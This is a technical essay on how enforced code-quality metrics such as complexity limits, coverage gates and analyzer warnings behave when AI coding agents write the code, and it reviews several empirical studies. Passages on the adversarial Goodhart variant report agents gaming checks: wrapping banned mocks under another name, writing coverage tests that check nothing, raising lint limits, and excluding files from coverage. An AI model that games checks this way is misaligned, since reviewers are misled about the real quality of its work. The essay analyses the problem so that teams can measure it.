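# Goodhart effects when code-quality metrics are enforced on AI-written code

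## The checks, the metrics and Goodhart's law

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it ends the task. Agents now produce code faster than people can read it, and many teams respond by setting numeric limits on the code, such as a maximum complexity for each function, a minimum share of lines that tests must run, and zero serious warnings from an analyzer. In *Agentic Code Quality*, Osmani (2026) treats such limits as a partial replacement for human code review and lists cyclomatic complexity, line length and mutation testing among them.

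Each of these numbers is a proxy for whether the code is correct and whether the next person or agent can change it safely, which are harder to measure. Under Goodhart's law, such proxies tend to become unreliable once somebody enforces them. Here, a Goodhart effect occurs when a metric improves because a team enforces it, but the quality it represents stays flat or falls.

A metric's effect also depends on how strictly a team enforces it. A blocking check, or gate, automatically rejects code until it meets a condition. An advisory report shows the agent the same measurement, but the agent may ignore it and still finish.

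### From edit to merge

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, lets users attach "hooks", small programs that run automatically at fixed moments. The earliest useful moment is right after the coding agent saves a file. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* includes an example that runs a linter (a program that checks code against a list of rules) after every edit. The edit has already happened by then, so the hook cannot block it. It can only pass its error text to the agent, so the report is advisory, however strongly it is worded.

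A hook can block the agent at two later points in the session. A hook that runs before a command can block it, so a team can stop the agent from committing a change (recording it in the project's history) while the code breaks a limit. The agent then receives the hook's message as the command's error. A hook that runs when the agent tries to finish can send it back to work.

To block an action by exit code, either hook has to end with code 2. Code 1, the usual Unix signal for failure, normally lets the action through, and so does a hook that times out before a command, unless the team has set a further option. A team that plugs in a slow or conventionally written checker may therefore believe the hook blocks actions when it only leaves a notice in a log, and may report that it "enforced" a metric when it did not.

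After the commit, the agent opens a pull request, a proposal to merge its change into the shared codebase. GitHub (2026) introduced a coverage gate for this stage, with a minimum percentage, a maximum permitted drop, or both. GitHub's *Resolving a block on your pull request* lists failure messages such as "Line coverage 22.0% is below minimum 50.0%" and advises adding or changing tests so that more lines run. Neither the message nor the advice mentions checking what those lines compute. For analyzer findings, the developer can fix each one or dismiss it. GitHub's *Setting code quality thresholds for pull requests* explains that a menu choice sets the rule to "Evaluate", which records the pull requests it would have stopped, or "Active", which stops them.

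*Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026), an article on Martin Fowler's software engineering site, describes a set-up with checks in most of these places. Agents rebuilt an analytics dashboard from scratch. A type checker, a linter, dependency rules and test coverage gave feedback during the session, a scan for leaked passwords ran before each commit, and the same automatic checks ran again on a clean machine after integration. The developer also rewrote some linter messages as advice to the agent. For numeric limits, this advice let the agent raise the limit slightly if it judged refactoring unnecessary or impossible.

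The agent frequently used that freedom on cyclomatic complexity, and on no other rule. The complexity rule was the only one without a custom message telling the agent that raising the limit should be a rare exception. When the developer pushed, the agent came up with good refactorings. This is one person's experience with one application, but it suggests that the wording of a failure message can determine whether an agent repairs the code or raises the limit.

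OpenAI took a different approach on a product whose roughly one million lines of code were all written by agents. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that the team put repair instructions in its custom linters' error messages, yet kept blocking gates at the merge to a minimum. The team reasoned that agents make it easy to correct code later, while waiting wastes a lot of time.

### What the metrics count

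Here is the shop's function. Parcels over 20 kilograms cost 15, other parcels cost 5, and express delivery doubles the total.

```python
def shipping(parcels, express):
    total = 0
    for parcel in parcels:
        if parcel.weight > 20:
            total += 15
        else:
            total += 5
    if express:
        total *= 2
    return total
```

PMD's *Index of code metrics*, part of the manual for an open-source analyzer, defines cyclomatic complexity as the number of independent paths through a block of code. For a single function, it equals the number of decision points plus one. `shipping` has three decision points, the loop and the two `if` statements, so it scores 4. Some measures add up complexity across a whole codebase. The erosion index, for example, is the share of size-weighted complexity in functions above a limit.

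Cognitive complexity is meant to measure how hard the control flow is to follow. It adds a point for each break in the straight-line flow, and extra points when one structure sits inside another. In `shipping` the loop adds 1, the `if` inside it 2, the `else` 1 and the last `if` 1, for a total of 5. Sonar, the company behind the analyzer SonarQube, gives an example where the cognitive and cyclomatic scores differ. A method that sums prime numbers with nested loops and a jump has a cognitive score of 7 but a cyclomatic score of 4, the same cyclomatic score as a much more readable method.

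Test coverage is the share of lines or branches that the tests run, whether or not any test checks a result. The mutation score is the share of small deliberate faults in the code that make at least one test fail. Five such faults in `shipping` would be replacing "over 20" with "20 or more", subtracting the 15, subtracting the 5, halving the express price instead of doubling it, and treating every order as express. Three possible tests score as follows.

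| Test, always with express delivery | Lines run | Branches run | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels of 30 and 3 kg, no check of the result | 100% | 5 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| Same parcels, checks that the price is 40 | 100% | 5 of 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Parcels of 30, 20 and 3 kg, checks that the price is 50 | 100% | 5 of 6 | 4 of 5 |

Line coverage is the same for all three. The last fault goes undetected in all of them because no test covers standard delivery, which is also the missing sixth branch. *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* describes a real case of the same kind in its dashboard project. One file had 100% statement coverage because a large acceptance test ran its code while testing something else. The file had no unit tests of its own, and 13 deliberate faults in it went undetected.

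Duplication is the amount of code that appears in more than one place. Tools such as Sonar's count a copy only above a minimum length, so a second copy of something as short as `shipping` can go uncounted. Analyzer issue counts are the number of rule violations reported by a static analyzer, a tool that reads code without running it. The count depends heavily on which rules are on. For example, `shipping` has several issues if a rule against unexplained constants is on, but may have none otherwise. In the dashboard project, the linter's default rules did not include the limits on complexity, function length and file length, and each new set of rules brought up a mixture of real problems and irrelevant ones. According to Sonar, most of the metrics SonarQube computes can serve as conditions of a gate.

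### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote about monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the better-known version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. In its formal model, a regulator who cannot act on the true goal directly picks a threshold for a metric and admits everything that reaches it, as a code-quality gate does.

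The regressional variant comes from measurement error. Selecting for an imperfect metric also selects for whatever makes the metric wrong. If a team generates twenty versions of `shipping` and keeps the least complex one (a method called best-of-n), it will tend to get a version that is clean, but also one that is short because it left something out, such as a check for negative weights.

In the extremal variant, pressure to meet the metric pushes the code to a point where the old relationship between the metric and quality no longer holds. For example, splitting a function usually helps the reader when it has 400 lines but may not when it has 12. The dashboard project shows signs of this. Limits on lines per file and per function led the agent to do plenty of useful refactoring, but in the user interface they also led it to create a growing chain of ever smaller components that did little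 except pass long lists of values to one another.

The causal variant occurs when the metric and the goal were correlated for a reason that enforcement doesn't affect. For example, high coverage may have gone with few bugs in a company's older projects because careful developers produced both. A coverage requirement would then raise coverage without adding the care that kept bugs low. In Manheim and Garrabrant's most direct sub-case, metric manipulation, the regulator changes the number and nothing else, as when a team drops its worst-tested files from the coverage report.

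The adversarial variant needs a second party with its own goal. A coding agent's goal may be just to finish the task, and a gate makes passing the check part of finishing. Manheim and Garrabrant model the agent's new goal as its old goal plus the regulator's metric. They call the result a cobra effect, after the story that a colonial bounty on dead cobras led people in India to breed them. Sharma and Garrote's *Maintaining Code Quality at Agent Speed* describes a version from Salesforce. Their team wanted fewer mocks, the stand-in objects that replace real components in a test, and built a gate that failed the build when one appeared. They report that agents forbidden to write mocks write thin wrappers that do the same job under another name, and that agents under pressure to raise coverage run lines of code without testing the logic. Sharma and Garrote give no counts, so their account shows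 that this happens but not how often.

None of this requires ill will, only a difference between what the agent pursues and what the team wanted. The same act can be causal or adversarial, depending on who chose the measure. A teacher who alters grades is a causal case if the teacher also chose grades as the measure, and an adversarial case if the teacher answers to someone else who chose it. Likewise, excluding a file from the coverage report is adversarial when the agent does it rather than the team.

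### How much of a gain is real

The regressional variant has an exact formula. Let higher scores be better, and write the metric as M = Q + E, where Q is quality and E is an error independent of it, both normally distributed with mean zero. Write E[Q | M = m] for the average quality of code whose metric reads m. For normal variables this average is a straight line in m with slope cov(Q, M)/var(M). Because the error is independent of quality, cov(Q, M) is just var(Q), and var(M) is var(Q) + var(E). So

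E[Q | M = m] = m · var(Q) / (var(Q) + var(E)).

Half the apparent gain is real if the error and quality have equal variances, and a quarter is real if the error's variance is three times that of quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to correct for, since anyone who knows the two variances can use them to discount the score.

The slope in the formula is always positive, so error of this kind can shrink a gain but cannot make quality fall as the metric rises. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) optimized language models against a learned scoring model and used a second model's score as the true score. The true score rose and then fell. Because simple noise could not cause this fall, the paper attributes it mainly to the extremal variant. It also warns that its models were too weak to manipulate the score on purpose, and that its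 results may not apply to models that can.

A gate admits every candidate with M above a threshold, and the same fraction relates the admitted candidates' average quality to their average M, both measured from the mean. If quality and error both have variance 1 and the gate is one standard deviation above the mean of M, about 16% of candidates pass. Their average quality is roughly 1.08 standard deviations above the mean, so the gate works well.

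All of this assumes that the gate picks among finished candidates, but a coding agent reads the failure message and edits the code until the check passes. If it can raise E without changing Q, for instance by adding tests that check nothing, it adds exactly the amount that was missing and every candidate passes. The accepted code then has the same average quality as it would with no gate, so the gain of 1.08 drops to zero. Most real agents probably fall between these two cases, because some violations are easier to fix than to get around.

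The slope can be negative if the edits that raise the metric also damage the code. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyzes the case where quality and error are correlated. With covariance k between them, the slope is (var(Q) + k) / (var(Q) + var(E) + 2k). The paper assumes that quality varies more than error, which keeps the slope positive. Without that assumption, the slope can be negative. For example, if var(Q) is 1, var(E) is 4 and k is −1.5, the slope is −0.25, so each point gained on the metric goes with a quarter of a point lost in quality.

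The size of the largest errors also matters. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that normally distributed errors weaken a metric only very slowly as selection gets stricter. When very large errors are common enough (a power-law tail thicker than that of the goal), stricter selection eventually does harm. The paper's rule of thumb for such heavy tails is that selecting more narrowly than the top 49% can backfire even if metric and goal correlate at 0.9. Neither paper measures code metrics, but one line in a configuration file can remove a module from the coverage report altogether, which creates a very large error with almost no effort.

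### Three possible results

Enforcing a metric can improve the code, improve the metric without changing the code's quality, or improve the metric while making the code worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the second outcome weak Goodhart, where pushing the metric further is useless for the goal, and the third strong Goodhart, where pushing it further is harmful.

All three can result from the delivery function. Say `shipping` has no tests and the team demands 100% line coverage. If the agent writes the first test in the table, which checks nothing, coverage rises from 0 to 100%, but the test will only catch future bugs that crash the function. If it writes the third test, the team gets real protection against later mistakes.

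But suppose the shop had meant that parcels of exactly 20 kilograms should also cost 15, and the agent misread this when it wrote the function. The correct price in the third test is then 70, but the test requires 50. If another agent fixes the comparison, the test will fail, and that agent may well put the bug back. Sharma and Garrote describe tests that preserve a mistake instead of exposing it as a typical risk when the same agent writes both the code and its tests. The test with the best mutation score in the table is now the harmful one, because mutation testing checks the tests against the code as written, not against what the shop wanted.

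Line coverage is 100% in every one of these cases. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs a withheld measure, one that the team neither shows to the agent nor enforces. Held-out tests, which the agent never sees, can measure correctness. A single test with a 20-kilogram parcel would have exposed the wrong price. The most direct measure of maintainability is a follow-on task, a later change to the accepted code, such as adding a third weight class for the shop.

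## Whether the metrics predict how easily agents can change the code

Enforcing a metric can make code easier to maintain only if better-scoring code is easier to maintain. To test this before anyone enforces a limit, researchers give agents the same task on code that scores well and on code that scores badly, then compare how often the agents succeed and how much work they need.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns complexity, size, duplication and analyzer warnings. Test coverage has to be evaluated differently, because its purpose is to show whether the tests would catch faults.

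### One program, clean and messy

Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) ran the most direct test in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* Both work for SonarSource, which sells SonarQube, and they measured cleanliness by violations of SonarQube's rules. They built six pairs of codebases. The two versions in each pair have the same architecture, dependencies and outward behavior, but one has far fewer violations.

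For three pairs, an agent degraded a clean SonarSource codebase by merging helper functions into their callers, copying logic and adding dead code. The pipeline rejected any pass that broke the tests. For the other three, an agent worked through the analyzer's list of violations in an open-source project that had many, which is close to what a zero-warnings gate would require.

The 33 tasks describe only what the program should do and name no files, so the agent has to find the relevant code itself. Hidden tests check the result. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted each task ten times on each version, for a total of 660 trials.

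Cleaner code did not help the agent pass more of the hidden tests. The agent passed 91.3% on the clean versions and 92.1% on the messy ones, though scores this high left little room for cleanliness to make a difference. The agent did need less work on the clean versions. It used 7.1% fewer input tokens and 8.5% fewer output tokens (the word fragments that models read and write, and that providers bill for), and it returned 34% less often to files it had already edited.

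These savings are small compared with the variation between identical runs. Among ten such runs, the one that used the most input tokens typically used about 2.5 times as many as the one that used the fewest. Excluding six control tasks, where the two versions barely differed, agents used fewer tokens on the clean code in 16 tasks and more in 11.

On tasks that spanned several modules, the agent used 10.7% fewer input tokens on clean code and revisited files half as often. On tasks in the most complex parts of the code, where a complexity limit would apply most often, it used 1.8% more on clean code. Trivedi and Schmitt explain that the cleanup had mostly spread the same complexity over more functions, so the agent had more places to read and edit.

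Two of their cases show how much an agent's token use depends on the way the code was split. In a Java library, the cleanup replaced two `switch` statements, each several hundred lines long, with short dispatchers and about ten named helpers each. An agent could then search for the right helper by name, and it used 35% fewer input tokens. In a job-scheduling service, the cleanup added helpers around the main launch logic but left that logic unchanged, and the agent used 8% more input tokens.

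The number of violations is also a poor measure of how much simpler the code became. In the three cleaned projects, violations fell by 72 to 88%, while cognitive complexity per thousand lines fell by only 5 to 9%. The largest complexity gap, 34 points per thousand lines against 217, was in one of the deliberately degraded pairs. In that pair, the agent used 29% fewer input tokens on the clean version, and 31% fewer after the researchers evened out the comments in the two versions. This suggests that large differences in complexity matter more than large differences in violations, but it is only one pair.

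Trivedi and Schmitt chose the codebases and wrote the tasks themselves, and they tested one model in one tool. They also didn't check whether the agent broke existing tests, so clean code could have prevented some breakage that their pass rate doesn't measure.

### The same functions by a human and an agent

Code can also be hard to build on for reasons that an analyzer does not measure. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) looked for such reasons in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* by comparing human-written and agent-written versions of the same functions. Their framework, CodeThread, starts from existing benchmark tasks, each with a real issue to fix and tests that check the fix.

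CodeThread has an agent try to fix an issue twice, once with its own version of certain functions and once with the human original. To create the agent's version, CodeThread deletes the function bodies, leaves the names and parameters, and has the agent write new bodies from a description. It keeps the result only if it passes the tests of existing behavior and doesn't happen to fix the issue already. The agent, the issue and the tests are the same both times, so the only planned difference is who wrote the earlier code.

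Four models worked on four benchmarks. In 12 of the 16 combinations, the model fixed fewer issues when it built on agent-written code. The largest drop in success rate was 13.1 percentage points, from 45.2% to 32.0%, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of longer tasks from professional codebases. The largest gain was 6.2 points, for Claude 4.5 Sonnet on a set of only 16 tasks. Each model tried each task once per version, so some of this variation is chance.

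To find out what caused the gap, Patel and colleagues examined the 454 cases in which only one of the two versions led to a fix. The human version won 64.3% of them. For the 405 cases with complete data, they fitted a logistic regression to predict which version won. The regression gives each feature an odds ratio, where 1 means the feature has no influence and 2 means that a one-unit increase doubles the odds that the human version won.

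| Difference between the agent's and the human's earlier code | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity | 0.92 | 0.53 to 1.61 |
| Cognitive complexity | 1.00 | 0.67 to 1.48 |
| Halstead volume (size in operators and operands) | 1.03 | 0.69 to 1.53 |
| Logical lines of code | 0.92 | 0.53 to 1.61 |
| Changed input validation or error handling | 1.83 | 1.15 to 2.92 |

None of the standard metrics helped predict the winner, but changes in how the code handles bad input did. Such changes can leave the metrics unchanged. Suppose an agent rewrites the delivery function, `shipping`, to read the weight with `getattr(parcel, "weight", 0)`. A parcel with no recorded weight used to cause an error, but now it silently counts as light and costs 5. The function's cyclomatic complexity stays the same, and every test with properly weighed parcels still passes. The change causes problems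 when a later task depends on the error, such as showing the customer a message when a weight is missing.

Two other features were significant. The human version was more likely to win on easier tasks and when the follow-on change added more lines to the agent code than to the human code. A team could not have used the extra lines as a warning, because they come from the later change and not the code it started from.

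The regression is weaker evidence against the metrics than it first looks. Its intervals are wide enough to allow a sizeable effect of complexity in either direction, probably in part because the four metrics overlap so much that their effects are hard to separate. The regression as a whole also explains little, with a pseudo-R² of 0.069. A language model assigned the labels for changed input handling, although a human check confirmed 48 of 50.

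Input handling does not account for most of the failures either. Patel and colleagues examined 262 cases in which the human version won and the agent's version differed in more than style or algorithm-neutral wording. A language model traced the failing test to the difference in only 20.6% of these cases, so most of the gap between human and agent code remains unexplained.

### When the earlier work is already broken

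CodeThread discards agent code that fails existing tests. In a real project the failure may go unnoticed, and the next agent then has to build on the faulty code. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, measured how much this matters using 100 sequences of three changes each, taken from the histories of 50 Python projects.

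An agent makes the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from its own. The researchers first replayed the developers' changes and confirmed that the tests for earlier changes kept passing, except where a later change deliberately replaced the behavior. So if an earlier test fails in the agent's version, the agent's work caused the failure. Five coding systems, each with two models, produced 1,996 paired results.

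| Agent's own history compared with the developers' | Pairs | New task solved | New task solved and earlier tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All later changes | 1,996 | −5.6 points | −14.0 points |
| Starting code already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 points | −21.9 points |
| Starting code passes earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 points | +2.3 points |

About nine-tenths of the 5.6-point disadvantage on new tasks comes from cases where the starting code already failed earlier tests. In the remaining cases, the disadvantage is too small to distinguish from zero (95% interval −4.0 to +1.1). The −21.9 figure is partly a result of the scoring, because a test that fails at the start counts against the agent unless the agent repairs the code without being asked. Agents almost never did this, since only 1.9% of the cases that started with failing tests ended with every test passing.

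The "broken" code failed tests for several reasons. In 28% of these cases, the agent had produced no valid change at the previous step, so the next task started without a feature that the developers' code had. In 38%, the code ran but gave wrong results, and in 26%, names or function signatures did not match what the tests expected. Such a mismatch might just mean the agent had made a reasonable choice of its own, but the disadvantage on the new task was still 4.4 points when the only failures were wrong results.

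Pan and colleagues also tested whether six properties of the agent's earlier change could predict later failures when the earlier tests had passed. The properties included the change's size and its cognitive complexity compared with the developers' change. None predicted which tasks the agent would fail when starting from agent code but solve when starting from the developers' code, though there were only 36 such failures, so the analysis could have missed a moderate effect. Lower complexity was associated with more successes from agent code on tasks that the agent had failed from the developers' code. This is only weak evidence for complexity metrics, because the researchers estimated 24 such relationships, and about one would look significant by chance.

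This result may be compatible with CodeThread's, although agent code did worse there despite having passed the existing tests. CodeThread's average drop on bug fixes was about 4 points, which is just inside the interval that Pan and colleagues report. Its larger drops came on new features and refactoring, while most of the changes in the three-step histories were short, with a median of 17 lines in the developers' version.

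Code that passes its tests can also cause problems later. In one of the histories, the task was to make a scheduling library work under Python 3. The developer defined the missing names once for the whole module, whereas the agent replaced them only in the function the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that change and the next. Code that the project added later used the names elsewhere, and 8 of 10 tests failed in the agent's version. A complexity limit would not have caught this, but an analyzer rule against undefined names probably would have once the new code was there.

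Other studies also point to broken behavior as the main problem. *SWE-CI* (2026), a benchmark that follows codebases through long series of changes, tested 20 models and found that they struggled most to avoid regressions, which are changes that break something that used to work. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that agents' pull requests in popular open-source projects needed no more follow-up work per line than humans' did. However, people chose the tasks in that sample and may have given agents the well-defined ones, an advantage that agents didn't have in the experiments.

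### Long code scores worse on almost everything

A 300-line function has more branches and nesting than a 10-line one, more chances to repeat something, and more lines that can trigger a rule or contain a bug. Because complexity, warnings and bugs all grow with length, complexity can correlate with the other two even if it has no effect of its own, a problem known as the size confound.

Counting warnings per line instead of per program can reverse a comparison. Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Functional Correctness*, ran static analyzers on 65,663 Python programs by 73 models. Programs by OpenAI's o3 averaged 6.4 warnings from the analyzer Pylint on easy tasks and 9.6 on hard ones. But the programs for hard tasks were also three times as long, so warnings per 100 lines fell from 52 to 26.

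In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) ran the largest test of the confound. They collected 787,562 open-source functions in Python, Java and C, and had three families of models write each one again from its description. They then correlated structural metrics with the number of analyzer findings, before and after adjusting for length.

The adjustment is a partial correlation. Write r(C, W) for the correlation between complexity and warnings, and let L be length. The correlation that remains when length is held constant is

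r(C, W | L) = [r(C, W) − r(C, L) · r(W, L)] / √[(1 − r(C, L)²)(1 − r(W, L)²)].

In human-written Java, findings correlated with complexity at about 0.49 and with length at 0.55. Adjusting for length reduced the correlation for complexity to 0.13. These figures imply that complexity and length correlate with each other at about 0.76, which is why complexity adds little once length is known. Complexity accounts for about 24% of the variation in findings before the adjustment and less than 2% after it. The correlation for the maintainability index, a composite score, went from −0.51 to −0.01.

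The study measures outcomes by counting analyzer findings, not confirmed bugs or failed changes. This would normally inflate the correlation between the metrics and the outcome, because about 14% of the findings in the human Java code were themselves violations of the rules on cyclomatic and cognitive complexity. The correlation still almost disappeared.

The confound also affects claims that AI-written code is simpler. The models' functions in this study had roughly half the lines and half the cyclomatic complexity of the human ones, but this may only be because the models' functions did less. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) compared files that were probably AI-written with similar human files already in use and found no significant difference in length and only small differences in structure.

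A complexity limit may therefore work much like a length limit. It could still be worthwhile if shorter functions are easier to change, but a team could get the same result by counting lines.

### Evidence in favor of the metrics

The best results for structural metrics concern CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that the company CodeScene computes for each file. It combines code smells, patterns that often signal poor design, such as complex functions, deep nesting and duplicated logic. CodeScene considers a file healthy if it scores at least 9. CodeScene employees did much of the research on CodeHealth.

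The older evidence is about human developers. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a 2022 study by Tornhill and Borg of 39 commercial codebases, where files with low scores took considerably longer to work on and had more defects. Low-scoring files also tend to be long, so a comparison like this needs an adjustment for size before it can count as evidence for the score itself.

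In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) limited differences in program size by using 5,000 Python solutions to programming contests, all between 60 and 120 lines long. Half were healthy and half were not. Six models had to refactor the programs, that is, improve their design without changing their behavior. A refactoring counted as broken if the program then failed its tests.

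All five mid-sized models broke healthy code less often than unhealthy code. The most reliable of them, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, broke 19% of healthy programs and 28% of unhealthy ones. The difference was smaller for stronger systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke 13% and 16%, and the same model inside Claude Code broke 4% and 5%. Neither difference was significant, but these two systems were tested on only 1,000 programs, so the test may have missed a small effect. If the trend is real, the score should matter less and less to whether newer agents succeed, which would fit the equal pass rates that Trivedi and Schmitt found.

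CodeHealth also predicted broken refactorings better than line count did, but the programs in the sample varied little in length, which limited how well line count could predict them. Neither measure was much use for predicting whether a particular program's refactoring would break. Simple decision trees that used the score, the length and the model's own uncertainty reached an AUC of 0.54 to 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Contest code is also unlike most production code, as Borg and colleagues acknowledge.

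Gullstrand Heander and colleagues tested CodeHealth on real projects and preregistered their main hypothesis. A fixed set of agents, using three models, reviewed and repaired 465 agent-written pull requests from 246 projects. For the same number of changed lines, each additional point of CodeHealth was associated with 3.5 to 6.1% fewer tokens, depending on the model. This amounts to 22 to 35% fewer tokens for a typical healthy pull request than for a typical unhealthy one.

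The study also provides rare evidence on individual metrics. Complex functions and complex conditions predicted higher repair costs for all three models, though the correlations were modest (0.15 to 0.21) after adjusting for the number of changed lines. Duplication did not predict repair costs for any model.

Agents also have to read the files they work on, and when the researchers adjusted for file size as well as the number of changed lines, the link between CodeHealth and cost disappeared. They interpret this as mediation, in which poor structure makes files larger and larger files cost more to review. If so, adjusting for size hides a real effect of structure. Alternatively, files may grow for other reasons, and their size may then lower the score and raise the cost. An observational study cannot determine which explanation is right. Under either one, an agent that raises the score to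 pass a gate but leaves the files as large as before would probably reduce the next agent's costs little or not at all.

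## Complexity limits: simpler code or only smaller functions

A coding agent can bring a function under a complexity limit by removing decisions, for instance by merging two branches that do the same work, or by moving some of them into a new function. Only removing decisions makes the program simpler, although moving them may make it easier to read if the new function does one clear job. Both changes can satisfy the limit, so researchers need to check more than the complexity score to find out which one the agent made.

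### The erosion index

Most of the experiments below use the erosion index. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, introduced it with a benchmark of the same name, in which agents extend their own programs step by step. Agents tend to add new logic to functions that are already large, and the index measures how much of a program's complexity has piled up in such functions. It first gives each function a mass:

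mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

The index is the share of all functions' total mass that comes from functions with a complexity above 10. Mass grows with the square root of length, so a function four times as long as an equally complex one has only twice the mass, and complexity counts for more than length. The cutoff of 10 follows Radon, an analyzer for Python.

Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 18 and 100 lines, and twelve small functions with a complexity of 3 and 16 lines each. The large function has a mass of 18 × √100 = 180. Each small one has a mass of 3 × √16 = 12, for a total of 144. The erosion index is 180 / 324, or 0.56.

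An agent now splits the large function into four functions of 25 lines each, with complexities of 6, 5, 5 and 5. No function is above 10 any more, so the index drops to 0. But the four new functions still contain the large function's 17 decision points, split 5, 4, 4 and 4. The sum of the complexity scores rises from 18 to 21, because every function starts at 1.

The index can also fall when nobody touches the complex function. Adding twelve more small functions would lower it to 180 / 468, or 0.38. The cutoff is also abrupt, because removing one branch from a function of complexity 11 takes the function's whole mass out of the numerator. An erosion index near zero therefore means that complexity is spread out, but the total can still be high.

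### Five kinds of feedback

*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) reports the largest experiment on complexity limits for agents. Chapados and Gagné work at Nera Software, and the study used its authors' own measurement tool. After each turn in which the agent changed code, the tool measured the changed functions and added a short message to the agent's context. The study had five arms.

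| Arm | Message after a turn that changed code |
|---|---|
| No messages | None |
| Reminder | General instructions on readable and tested code |
| Complexity | The same instructions, plus a list of changed functions with a complexity above 6 |
| Coverage | The same instructions, plus a list of changed functions with new or edited lines that the agent's own tests do not run |
| Combined | The same instructions, plus both lists |

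All the reports were advisory, and the instructions told the agent not to interrupt correct work for unnecessary refactoring.

The instructions in the reminder arm already encourage splitting. They tell the agent to extract coherent responsibilities into clearly named helper functions, to flatten nested code, and to replace repeated branches with shared logic or lookup tables. They also forbid arbitrary one-line wrappers and meaningless helpers. The difference between the reminder arm and the complexity arm is therefore the effect of adding measurements to sensible advice. A team whose gate prints only a number and a limit could get worse splits than those in this study.

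GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each worked on three Python benchmarks. In Commit0, the agent rebuilds one of 25 libraries from its specification. In SlopCodeBench, it builds a program over three to eight stages, and each stage starts with a fresh context but keeps the earlier code. In SWE-EVO, it updates an existing project to its next release. Hidden tests measured correctness on all three.

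### The effect on erosion

The table gives the erosion index at the end of the run. The first column of numbers is the level in the reminder arm, and the next three show how much each kind of report changed it. The last column compares the reminder with sending no messages. "n.s." marks a change whose 95% interval includes zero.

| Benchmark and model | Level with reminder | Complexity reports | Combined reports | Coverage reports | Reminder vs no messages |
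|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0, DeepSeek | 0.251 | −0.123 | −0.070 | +0.007 n.s. | −0.002 n.s. |
| Commit0, GLM | 0.231 | −0.120 | −0.096 | +0.015 n.s. | −0.021 n.s. |
| Commit0, Haiku | 0.122 | −0.070 | −0.054 | +0.021 | −0.078 |
| Commit0, Luna | 0.311 | −0.266 | −0.261 | 0.000 n.s. | −0.036 |
| SlopCodeBench, DeepSeek | 0.430 | −0.428 | −0.433 | +0.067 | −0.202 |
| SlopCodeBench, GLM | 0.530 | −0.529 | −0.504 | +0.056 | −0.180 |
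| SlopCodeBench, Haiku | 0.046 | −0.045 | −0.045 | +0.014 n.s. | −0.383 |
| SlopCodeBench, Luna | 0.696 | −0.692 | −0.687 | +0.108 | −0.133 |

(The comparisons use slightly different sets of tasks, which is why one drop is larger than the level it starts from.)

Complexity reports lowered erosion for every model on both benchmarks. On SlopCodeBench they removed almost all of it, and erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every stage even though the agent began each stage with a fresh context.

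On SWE-EVO the effect was tiny. The agents' starting code had an average index of 0.330, and complexity reports left the final index about 0.004 lower than the reminder did. The interval excluded zero for two of the four models. Most of the code in these projects predated the agent's work, and the reports named only functions that the agent had changed. A team that applies a limit to changed code in an old project would likely see a similarly small effect.

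With no messages, Claude Haiku 5.5's erosion on SlopCodeBench was about 0.43. The reminder alone lowered it to 0.046, and the complexity reports removed nearly all of the rest. Without the reminder arm, the whole drop would have seemed to come from the reports, although the reminder accounts for about nine-tenths of it. For GPT-6 Luna, the reminder lowered erosion only from about 0.83 to 0.70, and the complexity reports then took it almost to zero. Whether a team needs complexity measurements or only a reminder seems to depend heavily on the model.

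On SlopCodeBench, coverage reports on their own raised erosion by 0.06 to 0.11 for three of the four models. The study does not establish why. The agents may have focused on tests and given less attention to the general advice about structure, which they received in both arms.

The agents' edits are consistent with this kind of competition for attention. On Commit0, DeepSeek brought 46% of the functions named in the complexity reports under the limit by the end of the run when it received only those reports, but 23% when it also received coverage reports. All four models responded less to the complexity figures when coverage figures came with them, though still far more than without any figures. In the reminder arm, 1 to 18% of functions that were over the limit when the agent edited them ended up under it, depending on the model and benchmark. With complexity reports, the range was 46 to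 97%.

It remains unclear which part of the complexity message produces the effect. The message gives a target of 6 and names the functions that miss it, while the reminder gives no target. Chapados and colleagues suggest adding another arm that states the target without measuring the code, which would show whether the target alone is enough.

### Correctness

Complexity reports did not detectably change how many hidden tests the code passed. Compared with the reminder, the average change across the four models was +1.0 percentage points on Commit0 (95% interval −2.0 to +4.0) and +0.3 on SlopCodeBench (−1.2 to +1.8). The intervals for individual models also included zero on every benchmark, but they were wide, and on each benchmark some included losses of 6 points or more.

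The effect of the combined reports is harder to judge. On Commit0 they were associated with a gain of 3.1 points (−0.1 to +6.3), but much of this may reflect whether the library loaded at all. After the researchers added more runs, the gain was 2.0 points, and it fell to 0.1 when they excluded runs in which the hidden tests could not import or finish.

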